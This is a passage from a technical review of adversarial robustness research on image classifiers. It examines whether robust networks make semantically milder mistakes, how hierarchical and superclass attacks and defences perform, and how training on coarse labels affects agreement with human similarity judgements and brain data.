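Abreu and colleagues were surprised that their method worked only once the network could use non-robust features again, and offered two hypotheses. The first is that semantically targeted training organises the non-robust features by meaning, and the network can use them when an attack or corruption has degraded the robust ones. The second is that non-robust features are naturally closer to semantic categories than anyone expected, even though people cannot see them.

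The second hypothesis, if true, would weaken the claim about human categories more than the first, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. It also lacks an important control, a network given 200 epochs of ordinary adversarial training followed by 100 epochs of standard training, so the benefit could come from the change of training method rather than the semantic targets. WordNet supplied both the targets and one of the scores, so the staged network's success does not show that a network finds the hierarchy by itself. A more direct test of the second hypothesis would measure the severity of mistakes in networks trained only on non-robust features, like those of Ilyas and colleagues.

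A simpler explanation that requires neither hypothesis is also possible. If attacks during ordinary adversarial training mostly make the network mistake an image's class for a similar one, the training mostly penalizes confusion between similar classes. The remaining mistakes could then be more severe on average, whatever features the network uses.

In *Addressing Discrepancies in Semantic and Visual Alignment in Neural Networks*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (June 2023) studied a different problem, which is that semantic and visual similarity usually coincide. They regrouped the 25 classes in five CIFAR-100 superclasses (flowers, furniture, insects, carnivores and vehicles) so that each new group had one class from each superclass. One group contained rose, couch, butterfly, lion and motorcycle. They then used a diffusion model to blend images of classes in the same new group, such as a butterfly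 with a couch, and added the blends to the training data, labelling each one half as one class and half as the other.

Under attack, networks trained on the blends made a considerably larger share of their mistakes inside the new groups, and a smaller share inside the original groups, than a standard network did. On unaltered images, these shares differed little. The study shows that training can make mistakes follow a grouping that nobody would recognise from the pictures. It doesn't retest the 2022 result, because it included no adversarially trained network.

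### Attacked cats on CIFAR-10

The best-known evidence to the contrary comes from Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. They attacked adversarially trained networks on six datasets and counted which classes the networks confused. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, most mistakes confused one animal with another or one vehicle with another. On STL-10, attacks almost never made a network classify a dog as a truck. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also confused semantically closer classes more often.

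With only two large groups, though, many mistakes are mild by chance. A cat in CIFAR-10 has nine possible wrong answers, of which five are animals, so a network that picked wrong answers at random would choose an animal 56% of the time. In CIFAR-100, only four of the 99 wrong answers share the right superclass:

| Label set | Wrong answers in the same group | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animal | 5 of 9 | 55.6% |
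| CIFAR-10, vehicle | 3 of 9 | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 of 99 | 4.0% |
| The 25 regrouped classes of 2023 | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |

A score of 60% would be close to chance for CIFAR-10 cats but 15 times the chance level on CIFAR-100.

Tian and colleagues also give the predictions of a network trained with TRADES for all 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set. In one experiment they replaced the backgrounds of the photographs with plain white. Adding up their counts gives:

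| Cat images | Mistakes | Another animal | A vehicle | Share that are animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 290 | 248 | 42 | 86% |
| attacked | 738 | 641 | 97 | 87% |
| white background | 258 | 188 | 70 | 73% |
| white background, attacked | 597 | 442 | 155 | 74% |

The share of animals is well above the 56% expected by chance in every row, so the confusions follow the division between animals and vehicles. The attack hardly changes that share, but it more than doubles the number of cats classified as vehicles.

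The white backgrounds complicate the semantic interpretation. They made the network more accurate under attack, as intended, but they also raised the number of attacked cats classified as vehicles from 97 to 155. Most of the increase came from "airplane", which rose from 34 to 76. Some of the original confusion among animals may therefore have come from shared surroundings such as grass. White could also resemble a pale sky, so the new backgrounds may have been misleading too.

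A second experiment by Tian and colleagues supports a role for backgrounds. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST's handwritten digits, giving some digits the same colours. Under attack, the robust network confused digits that shared a background, such as 2 and 3. The effect was much weaker without an attack. The confusion matrix has the same kind of blocks as the one for animals and vehicles, even though sharing a background colour does not make digits related in meaning.

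Tian and colleagues did not publish the same confusion counts for standard networks, so their results cannot show that adversarial training made the mistakes milder. Bai and colleagues attacked both kinds of network and found more grouping in the robust kind, but their attack may have been too strong for a fair comparison.

### Ordinary ImageNet networks under attack

Standard networks can also make mild mistakes under attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) tested seven standard networks, from AlexNet to two vision transformers, on 19,025 photographs that all seven classified correctly. Perturbations created using one network and tested on the others produced 289,244 successful adversarial examples. In about 71% of these, the wrong answer was already among the network's top five classes for the unaltered photograph.

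They also counted how often the wrong answer stayed in the same WordNet category. The chance levels here assume that every wrong class is equally likely:

| Category | Classes | Mistakes inside the category | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| organism | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| artifact | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% |
| canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
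| feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| device | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% |
| mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the figures don't support the idea that robust networks organise classes semantically, though people sometimes read them that way. If anything, they weaken the case built on Tian and colleagues' results, because mistakes under attack can follow the label hierarchy without robust training. The low figure for mechanisms suggests that the grouping depends on appearance, since mechanisms can look very different from one another.

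The attacks also differ from those used on robust networks. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed PGD a budget of 38/255, more than nine times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, so that enough perturbations would fool a second network. Because the perturbations were not optimised for that second network, they may have acted partly like ordinary noise. An attack computed directly on a standard network can push an image much further into the wrong class, so the mistakes might be less mild.

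### Milder on average, but more severe mistakes in total

All these studies report shares or averages, which say little about how many severe mistakes a network makes. Suppose a standard and a robust network each classify 1,000 unaltered images, and then the same images under attack. These counts are invented:

| Images | Network | Mistakes | Mild | Severe | Share mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
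| unaltered | standard | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| unaltered | robust | 400 | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| attacked | standard | 950 | 570 | 380 | 60% |
| attacked | robust | 600 | 300 | 300 | 50% |

On the unaltered images, a larger share of the robust network's mistakes are mild, but its number of severe mistakes is 60 higher. Under attack, a smaller share of its mistakes are mild, but its number of severe mistakes is 80 lower. Someone who wanted to avoid severe mistakes and looked only at the shares would therefore choose the wrong network in both cases.

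Real error rates show how much this matters. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured them for a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an l-infinity budget of 0.03. They did not measure mistake severity. The last column assumes that 40% of the standard network's mistakes are severe, and gives the share at which the robust network would make equally many severe mistakes:

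| Images | Standard, errors | Robust, errors | Break-even severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 20.9% | 32.2% | 26% |
| corrupted | 58.1% | 71.4% | 33% |
| attacked | 94.1% | 70.3% | 54% |

The robust network makes more mistakes than a standard network on unaltered photographs, so its mistakes would have to be much milder to make up for their number. Under attack, it makes far fewer mistakes, so it would make fewer severe ones even if its mistakes were a good deal more severe on average.

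*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* showed that a network can improve the average severity of its mistakes by adding mild ones. This is unlikely to explain why the standard network had a better average than the robust one on unaltered images in the 2022 study by Abreu and colleagues, because the standard network would have had to be less accurate, which would be very unusual. The robust network probably made more mistakes, and if a larger share of them were severe, it also made more severe mistakes in total, which makes the result stronger. The same conclusion does not follow for images under attack, because the standard network probably made far more mistakes on them.

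Averaging the distance over all images, with correct answers counted as zero, avoids rewarding additional mild mistakes. However, *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) points out that this average favours whichever network makes fewer mistakes, even if they are no milder. The paper suggests looking for a smaller total distance with no loss of accuracy. For robust networks, that again requires a comparison with standard networks of matching accuracy.

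### Severity at larger training budgets

Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, found that larger perturbation budgets in training made mistakes more severe, whereas one might expect the reverse if robustness made mistakes milder. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks at three l-infinity budgets on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. They measured severity by the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted species. Confusing two species of the same genus counts as 1, and confusing two whose closest shared group is an order counts as 3.

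| Budget | Clean accuracy | Average severity, unaltered | Robust accuracy | Average severity, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.40% | 3.21 | 12.33% | 3.20 |
| 6/255 | 24.87% | 3.44 | 7.13% | 3.44 |
| 8/255 | 19.65% | 3.76 | 4.31% | 3.71 |

As the attack budget grows, the networks make more mistakes and the average mistake gets worse. The average mistake under attack is close in severity to the average mistake on unaltered images, partly because Jeanneret and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly and included its existing mistakes in the attacked average. At a budget of 4/255, those existing mistakes make up 78% of all mistakes.

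The comparison did not include a standard network, so it cannot show whether a small budget is better or worse than none. The networks were also very inaccurate, and a classifier that has learned little tends to make mistakes closer to random ones, so lower accuracy alone might explain the rise in severity. But Bertinetto and colleagues found that accuracy and severity don't always move together in standard ImageNet networks.

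Jeanneret and colleagues made mistakes milder by explicitly teaching networks the label hierarchy, from broad groups to progressively narrower ones, with adversarial training throughout. At 8/255, this lowered the average severity of mistakes on unaltered images from 3.76 to 3.49 and raised accuracy on those images to 23.29%. Ordinary adversarial training had evidently not captured all the useful information in the hierarchy.

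### Broad and narrow categories

Abreu et al. and Tian et al. may both be right, because they measure mistakes at different levels of the hierarchy. Mistaking a dog for a frog counts as mild on CIFAR-10 because both are animals, whereas mistaking a wolf for a fox on CIFAR-100 counts as leaving the superclass. A robust network could therefore keep animals apart from vehicles and still be worse than a standard one at staying within narrower groups.

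Path similarity might not reveal this, even though it covers the whole tree. Under its formula, 1/(p + 1), an extra link changes the score much more between close classes than between distant ones. Suppose a standard network makes ten mistakes, five at two links and five at 14 links, where it confuses animals with vehicles. Its average is (5 × 1/3 + 5 × 1/15)/10 = 0.20. A robust network makes three mistakes at two links and seven at eight links, all between animals. Its average is (3 × 1/3 + 7 × 1/9)/10 = 0.18. The robust network never confuses an animal with a vehicle, yet it scores worse on path similarity and has a smaller share of mistakes at the closest distance.

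This explanation is consistent with the tests on new subclasses, where any advantage of robust networks seemed confined to broad categories.

The newest evidence, however, casts some doubt on the broad grouping too. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined which classes lie near an image in standard and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the answer, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They recorded the class that each direction led to and measured how evenly the classes were spread, using entropy:

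$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here p_k is the share of directions that lead to class k. Entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if all wrong classes are equally common. Adversarial training raised entropy for eight of the ten classes, for example from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats and from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer. Entropy fell for birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues concluded that, after adversarial training, the classes near an image correspond less closely to those that are similar in meaning.

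Entropy alone does not establish that a network's mistakes are semantically close, because it does not depend on which classes are involved. If half the directions from a cat lead to "dog" and half to "truck", the entropy is 0.69 with natural logarithms. If they are spread evenly over the five other animals, it rises to 1.61, although none of them leads to a vehicle. Five classes cannot produce a higher value than 1.61, so if Paiton and colleagues used natural logarithms, the robust network's 1.97 for cats means that some directions must lead to vehicles.

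That is compatible with what Tian and colleagues found. An ordinary attack searches for the most damaging perturbation, which for an image of a cat may usually change the prediction to "dog". The later directions in the 2026 study require larger perturbations, which can change the prediction to "truck" even if the nearest boundary is with another animal.

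## Attacks that change the coarse label

An ordinary attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, and for a photograph of a cat the easiest one to produce is often "dog". But some errors do far more damage than others. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving system, for which mistaking a pedestrian for a car is much worse than mistaking a car for a bus. If adversarial training on fine labels such as "cat" and "truck" also teaches a network what animals have in common, the network should resist attacks designed to make it label a cat as a vehicle.

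### How the attack differs from an ordinary one

Ma and colleagues call an adversarial example hierarchical if the new answer lies outside the correct superclass. A cat classified as a dog does not qualify, while a cat classified as a truck does. To find such examples, the attacker changes the loss. Let p_k be the probability the network gives to class k, y the correct class, and z the set of classes in its superclass. An ordinary attack raises the first of these losses, and a hierarchical attack can raise the second:

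$$L_{\text{fine}} = -\log p_y, \qquad L_{\text{coarse}} = -\log \sum_{k\in z} p_k$$

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat these probabilities, and two perturbations each take 0.3 away from "cat":

| | cat | dog | truck | Fine loss | Coarse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| perturbed towards dog | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| perturbed towards truck | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.69 |

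The ordinary loss is the same for both perturbations. The coarse loss rises only for the one that leads to "truck".

Jeanneret and colleagues used this second loss in one of their attacks, approximating each group's sum with its highest-scoring class. Ma and colleagues used a slower method. They ran PGD to lower −log p_t for each class t outside the correct superclass, and counted an image as robust only if the attack failed for every t. A CIFAR-10 cat has four such targets and a CIFAR-100 image has 95, so they tested only 1,000 images on CIFAR-100. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) compared 20 attacks of this general kind for accuracy, speed and stability.

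### Why coarse robust accuracy cannot be lower than fine

Suppose a network outputs only fine labels, and we read the coarse label off the fine one, so that "cat" counts as "animal". Let f(x) be the fine answer, T(k) the superclass of class k, and S the set of allowed perturbations. If an image is robust at the fine level, then

$$f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for all } \delta\in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad T(f(x+\delta)) = T(y) \ \text{ for all } \delta\in S$$

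Every image that counts towards fine robust accuracy therefore also counts towards coarse robust accuracy, so the coarse figure cannot be lower. This holds however the classes are grouped, even for a superclass such as "cat, truck and frog", and it holds for standard networks too. Higher robustness on coarse labels is not, by itself, evidence of semantic organisation.

The proof is about the worst perturbation in S, which real attacks only approximate. It also assumes that a correct fine label implies a correct coarse label. This holds for classifiers that choose the coarse label first and then pick a fine label within it. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) describes separate attacks on the two levels of such classifiers. But a network with independent outputs for the two levels could label the same image "cat" and "vehicle", so its coarse accuracy could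 be lower than its fine accuracy.

Comparing groupings within one robust network would give better evidence. Researchers could measure coarse robust accuracy for the real superclasses and for many random groupings of the same sizes, then repeat this on a standard network to see whether adversarial training increases the real superclasses' advantage. At the usual perturbation budgets, a standard network scores close to zero however the classes are grouped, so the average size of the smallest successful perturbation would be a more useful measure there.

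In *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues measured how large a perturbation must be to change the class, or the group of classes, that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to an image. The smallest perturbation that changed the class had an average l2 length of 0.149. Changing the group took 0.216 when the groups were animals, airplane with ship, and automobile with truck, but only 0.171 with three arbitrary groups. However, the arbitrary groups are easier to leave regardless of what the network has learned, because an image has on average 6.6 classes outside its group, compared with 5.6 for the other grouping.

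They also searched for the division into groups that made it hardest for attacks to change the predicted class to one in another group, relative to one in the same group. Among all 34,105 ways of dividing the ten classes into four groups, the best put cat with bird, frog and deer; dog with horse; airplane with ship; and automobile with truck. No group mixed animals with vehicles, although the network had no adversarial training. With three groups, however, the best division put airplanes and ships with cats, deer, birds and frogs.

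### Superclass attacks on networks trained with fine labels

None of the three studies of hierarchical defences, by Ma, Jeanneret, and Dong and their colleagues, compared real and random groupings in an adversarially trained network. They do show how much protection fine labels give. These are Ma and colleagues' results from 2021 for an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps. The middle dataset consists of 25 CIFAR-100 classes in five superclasses:

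| Dataset | Training | Fine accuracy, ordinary attack | Coarse accuracy, ordinary attack | Coarse accuracy, hierarchical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 0.00% | 79.73% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 47.65% | 87.40% | 72.00% |
| 25 classes | standard | 0.00% | 65.52% | 0.00% |
| 25 classes | adversarial | 24.12% | 70.68% | 42.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | standard | 0.01% | 24.89% | 0.00% |
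| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 21.36% | 37.80% | 24.60% |

Adversarial training on fine labels protects the superclass as well. Under an ordinary attack, the standard CIFAR-10 network still places 80% of images in the right superclass, but only because that attack isn't designed to change the superclass.

The robust network protected an image's superclass much better than its class on CIFAR-10, but only slightly better on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack made the network misclassify 52% of images, and the hierarchical attack pushed 28% out of their superclass. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 79% and 75%. The small gap on CIFAR-100 is not surprising, because 95 of the 99 wrong classes lie outside the image's superclass. Random groups of five classes might give about as much protection as the real superclasses.

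Jeanneret and colleagues aimed attacks at each level of the biological tree in iNaturalist-H, Bertinetto and colleagues' version of the species dataset. At a budget of 4/255, an attack on the order (the level above families) lowered a robust network's accuracy on species from 31.4% to 16.4%, while ordinary PGD lowered it to 12.3%. Attacks on higher groups succeeded less often, but the mistakes they caused were 0.86 to 1.67 levels more severe on average, depending on the level attacked. Jeanneret and colleagues did not report accuracy on orders, so their figures cannot be compared with those of Ma and colleagues.

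In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of CLIP that earlier researchers had made robust using only base classes, the most specific labels in ImageNet. CLIP classifies an image by choosing among texts such as "This is a photo of a zebra". To test superclasses, Dong and colleagues replaced the class names in these texts with broader ones, such as "equine". CLIP then chooses the coarse label separately from the specific one, so the proof does not apply.

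The paper describes these models as performing poorly on superclasses. In the baseline for its main comparison, AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 lowered accuracy on base classes from 52.6% to 37.6%, and on superclasses from 61.8% to 47.2%. The model was more accurate on superclasses both before and after the attack, but the attack lowered both accuracies by about 15 points, so superclasses were not much harder to attack.

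### Adding the hierarchy to adversarial training

All three studies taught robust networks the label hierarchy and reported gains, which suggests that the networks had not already learned all of it.

Ma and colleagues replaced the single network with one that predicts the superclass and a separate one for the subclasses of each superclass. They trained each of these adversarially and multiplied the probabilities:

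$$P(y\,|\,x) = P(z\,|\,x)\,P(y\,|\,x,z)$$

If the coarse network gives "animal" 0.9 and the animal network gives "cat" 0.7, the probability of "cat" is 0.63. The table shows coarse accuracy under the hierarchical attack, with 200 PGD steps for CIFAR-100:

| Dataset | Training | One network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 72.00% | 79.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 79.76% | 81.23% |
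| 25 classes | adversarial | 42.20% | 52.32% |
| 25 classes | TRADES | 48.04% | 58.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial | 24.00% | 24.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.80% | 28.90% |

The gains on the two smaller datasets are substantial, and on CIFAR-10 the separate networks had fewer parameters in total than the single one. With adversarial training, however, their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10's fine labels was 79.8%, compared with 84.3% for the single network. On CIFAR-100, the improvement was four images in 1,000 with adversarial training and one in 1,000 with TRADES, though Ma and colleagues call it significant. The 21 separate networks used there had about four times as many parameters as the single network.

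Their attacks were all versions of PGD, and at least one was weaker than intended. When they trained the separate networks without adversarial examples, the "worst-case" attack on the whole system left 3.3% of CIFAR-100 images in the right superclass, while attacking the coarse network alone left none.

A simpler way to add the hierarchy made a network much more vulnerable to the hierarchical attack. Ma and colleagues adversarially trained one small CIFAR-10 network on the sum of a fine and a coarse loss. Its coarse accuracy under an ordinary attack was 87.4%, compared with 84.1% without the coarse loss, but under the hierarchical attack it was 22.3%, compared with 77.4%. The same network scored 38.3% on fine labels under ordinary PGD, but its true robust accuracy on fine labels is at most 22.3%, because every image pushed out of its superclass is also misclassified at the fine level. Ordinary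 PGD had therefore missed many successful attacks.

Jeanneret and colleagues used their curriculum, which moves from broad biological groups to single species. Each new group's weights start as a copy of its parent's. They report that, averaged across their attacks, the curriculum raised robust accuracy by 1.85% and reduced severity by 0.17.

The main comparison slightly favours the curriculum networks, which trained on each batch eight times, while the ordinary networks trained on each six times. With equal training on each batch, the curriculum still raised accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 11.07% to 12.15% and lowered average severity from 3.25 to 3.01. Most of the gain came from the order of the tasks, since a curriculum without copied weights reached 11.90% and 3.05. Against a version of AutoAttack aimed at the order, the curriculum raised accuracy at 8/255 from 4.97% to 7.08% and lowered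 severity from 4.92 to 4.76.

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on base classes and up to five levels of superclasses together. A single perturbation of each image raises the weighted sum of the losses at all levels, with a weight of 1 for base classes that falls in equal steps to 1/6 for the broadest groups. They also moved the comparison of images and text into hyperbolic space, where the available room grows very quickly towards the edge, so that a branching tree fits with little distortion. These are average accuracies, with AutoAttack as the attack:

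| Training | Base classes, clean | Base classes, attacked | Superclasses, clean | Superclasses, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base classes only | 52.62% | 37.62% | 61.80% | 47.20% |
| several levels, ordinary space | 53.24% | 38.16% | 68.31% | 55.38% |
| several levels, hyperbolic space | 62.14% | 42.72% | 71.68% | 57.13% |

The full method raises superclass accuracy under attack by almost ten points. It raises clean superclass accuracy by the same amount, so the attack still lowers accuracy by 14.6 points, as it did before. The model has become better at recognising superclasses, but it is less clear that it has become more robust to attacks on them. The version in ordinary space reduces the drop to 12.9 points. It barely improves robustness on base classes, so most of the full method's gain there must come from its other parts.

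### Whether a meaningless hierarchy would help as much

These gains suggest that ordinary adversarial training had taught the networks at most part of the hierarchy. That inference assumes that the networks improved because the groups were meaningful. As with the clustering penalty of Bai and colleagues, any grouping might help, and so might starting with an easier task. The obvious control is to assign classes to groups at random, keeping the group sizes the same.

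Neither Ma and colleagues nor Jeanneret and colleagues ran a control with random hierarchies. Bertinetto and colleagues, whose setup Jeanneret and colleagues followed, had run one in 2019 for standard training. Random hierarchies gave much worse hierarchical distances than real ones, but sometimes fewer mistakes. A meaningless hierarchy can therefore improve accuracy without making mistakes less severe.

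Dong and colleagues tested a partly random hierarchy with adversarial training. They assigned up to 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to random superclasses, which lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.6% to 43.1%. The baseline without a hierarchy scored 39.1%, so about four of the 5.5 points gained remained when a fifth of the assignments were random. They expect a fully random hierarchy to do no better than having none, but did not test one. Some of the base-class gain might well remain with a fully random hierarchy, since most of it seems to come from other parts of their method.

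Alkhouri and colleagues did compare complete groupings, again without adversarial training. They gave a CIFAR-10 network extra outputs for the coarse labels and measured the average smallest perturbation before and after:

| Groups | To change the fine label | To leave the group |
|---|---|---|
| animals; airplane, ship; automobile, truck | 0.149 → 0.192 | 0.216 → 0.396 |
| three arbitrary groups | 0.149 → 0.207 | 0.171 → 0.241 |
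| airplane, bird; automobile, ship, truck; cat, dog; deer, frog, horse | 0.149 → 0.194 | 0.182 → 0.244 |
| four arbitrary groups | 0.149 → 0.202 | 0.168 → 0.220 |

For fine labels, the arbitrary groups helped slightly more than the sensible ones. For coarse labels, the sensible groups helped much more with three groups (an 83% increase against 41%), but hardly more with four (34% against 31%). The increases in the last column are partly due to a stricter test, in which an attack on the new networks had to fool both the fine and the coarse outputs. This test applied to every row, so it does not explain why arbitrary labels made the fine answers harder to change.

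## The effect of training on coarse or fine labels

Most comparisons of robust and standard networks change the training method and keep the labels the same. But if changing the labels alone can make a standard network organise images more as humans do, robustness is not necessary for that organisation, and researchers may have attributed an effect of the labels to adversarial training. For example, many of the early reconstructed images came from networks trained on nine merged animal classes instead of the original 203.

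### ImageNet in eight classes

*Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) provides the best evidence for an effect of labels. Mehta and Bonner trained networks on ImageNet photographs sorted into 2 to 64 classes and compared them with networks trained on the same photographs with the usual 1,000 classes. Within each architecture, only the labels changed. None of the networks were adversarially trained.

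To make the coarse labels, they ran all 1.26 million images through an existing network, such as CLIP, and applied principal component analysis to its outputs. This method finds the direction along which the outputs vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each image has a score on each of these components. If the score is above the median for all images, the image gets a 1 for that component, and otherwise a 0. The first n of these digits b give the label:

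$$y_i^{(n)} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} 2^{\,n-j}\, b_{ij}$$

Each component gives an image one binary digit, so three components give eight classes. An image with the digits 1, 0, 1 belongs to class 5 (4 + 0 + 1), and dropping the last digit puts it in class 2 of the four-class version. In CLIP, the first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second separates big cats from fruit on branches. Each image gets its own label, so two photographs of the same breed of dog can end up in different classes. New networks, trained from scratch, then learned to predict these labels.

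### Representational similarity analysis

The units of a network do not correspond to places in a brain or to people's judgements, so nobody can compare them one by one. Representational similarity analysis compares which items each system treats as alike. Mehta and Bonner's version has three steps:

1. Record the network's response to each item as a list of numbers, a.
2. Compute the distance between every two items as one minus the correlation of their lists, and do the same for the brain or behavioural data:

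$$D_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(a_i, a_j)$$

3. Rank the pairs of items by distance in each system, and correlate the two rankings.

Suppose three units respond (3, 2, 1) to a cat, (3, 1, 2) to a dog and (1, 2, 3) to a truck. The correlation between cat and dog is 0.5, so their distance is 0.5. Cat and truck have a correlation of −1 and a distance of 2, and dog and truck are 1.5 apart.

For m pairs without ties, the correlation of the rankings is

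$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. These invented rankings of four items run from the most similar pair to the least similar:

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| truck, ship | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| dog, truck | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| cat, truck | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| cat, ship | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| dog, ship | 6 | 5 | 6 |
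| Correlation with people | | 0.83 | 0.49 |

A network can score well on this measure by getting only the broad groups right. Network A gets every rank wrong but scores well because it keeps animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles. Network B gets four ranks right but scores much lower because it puts the cat next to the truck.

The 2014 paper *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* had already used the method to show that a network trained on 1.2 million labelled images matched recordings from a high-level area of human visual cortex better than models trained with few labels or none.

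### Results and controls

Mehta and Bonner compared their networks with brain scans of eight people, recordings from two macaques, and human similarity judgements from the THINGS dataset. These judgements came from about 4.7 million odd-one-out trials with 12,340 people. Earlier researchers had condensed the choices into 66 numbers for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and Mehta and Bonner used those numbers to calculate how different people judged the objects to be.

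Networks trained on as few as eight classes resembled high-level visual cortex at least as closely as those trained on 1,000. This advantage depends partly on how the networks are compared with the brain. When Mehta and Bonner instead reweighted each network's features to predict the brain scans, networks trained on eight classes came close to those trained on 1,000, and networks trained on 32 matched them.

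The effect on similarity judgements was larger. Networks trained on eight classes clearly beat the 1,000-class network, and the one whose labels came from CLIP also beat every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP. Mehta and Bonner did not test the lead over existing models for statistical significance, and those models differ from theirs in training data and method. None of the models compared was adversarially trained, so the study does not show how a robust network would rank.

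A network trained on 10,000 images with coarse labels also beat the 1,000-class network trained on about a million. But the coarse labels came from CLIP, which had learned from far more images, so the smaller network indirectly relied on much more data than its own training set.

The choice of classes matters as well as their number. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by the principal components of their raw pixels, which capture features such as brightness and colour layout, networks trained on these classes matched visual cortex less well than an untrained network. They also defined eight classes using three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by name, and the researchers checked the result. Networks trained on these eight classes matched the human brain data as well as networks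 trained on all 1,000, and matched similarity judgements better, so coarse labels need not come from another vision network to have this effect.

WordNet labels also worked, but not at the coarsest levels. Agreement with people rose as the number of WordNet classes increased from 2 to 57. The networks trained on these labels surpassed the 1,000-class network on similarity judgements at ten classes, but on brain data only at 57. Mehta and Bonner trained just one network for each label set, but the results suggest that merging classes as far as possible is not always best.

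Another control tests whether the coarse network had merely lost fine distinctions, as a robust network might. Mehta and Bonner reduced the 1,000-class network's representation to its leading principal components, which removes the smaller sources of variation. This did not reproduce the coarse network's agreement with people, which was always higher when three or more components were used. Training on coarse labels had also changed the main directions of variation. Adversarial training could still work by shrinking the directions that encode fine distinctions, because it does not necessarily suppress the directions with the least variation.

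### Whether similarity judgements favour coarse categories

The THINGS trials favor a network that has learned broad categories. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out that the three images in each trial were chosen at random, so people's choices mostly reflect superordinate categories, such as "animal" or "food".

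This is because random trials rarely require distinguishing among living things. Mehta and Bonner classify 205 of the 1,854 objects as living things. A random trial of three objects includes exactly two living things 3.3% of the time, and the broad category is then often sufficient to pick the odd one out. Only 0.13% of trials have three living things, where people have to decide whether, say, a gorilla is more like a wolf or a parrot. Representational similarity analysis has the same imbalance, since only 1.2% of object pairs consist of two living things.

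Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network agreed better with people than the 1,000-class network in all ten groups of objects, and for 82% of individual objects. But they scored each object by its distances to all the other objects, not just those in its group. The score for "gorilla" therefore depends mostly on how far the network places it from things like engines and asparagus. The eight-class network's advantage in every group does not show that it has learned the finer relations within any of them.

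A network can agree better with these judgements while losing fine structure. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation of CLIP's representations to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices. Afterwards, only 12.2% of ImageNet test images still had the same nearest neighbour, and the representations were worse for learning new categories from a few examples. When they also penalised changes to local structure, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people was only slightly lower. Representations that agree with people almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in fine detail.

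Even at the coarse level, agreeing with these judgements differs from following a label hierarchy. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, built an odd-one-out test from the CIFAR-100 superclasses. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet generally did better on this test, but the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on the human judgements was only 0.099. No model could match more than about 67% of the human choices, because people often disagree about the same three images.

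This doesn't invalidate the THINGS results, because people do group things broadly when they compare a wolf, a cake and a hammer. But the results support a narrower conclusion than "human-like representations" suggests. Testing whether coarse labels also improve finer relations would require many more trials in which all three objects belong to one broad category. Those trials could use the levels in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which range from terriers to animals.

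### Hierarchy in standard networks

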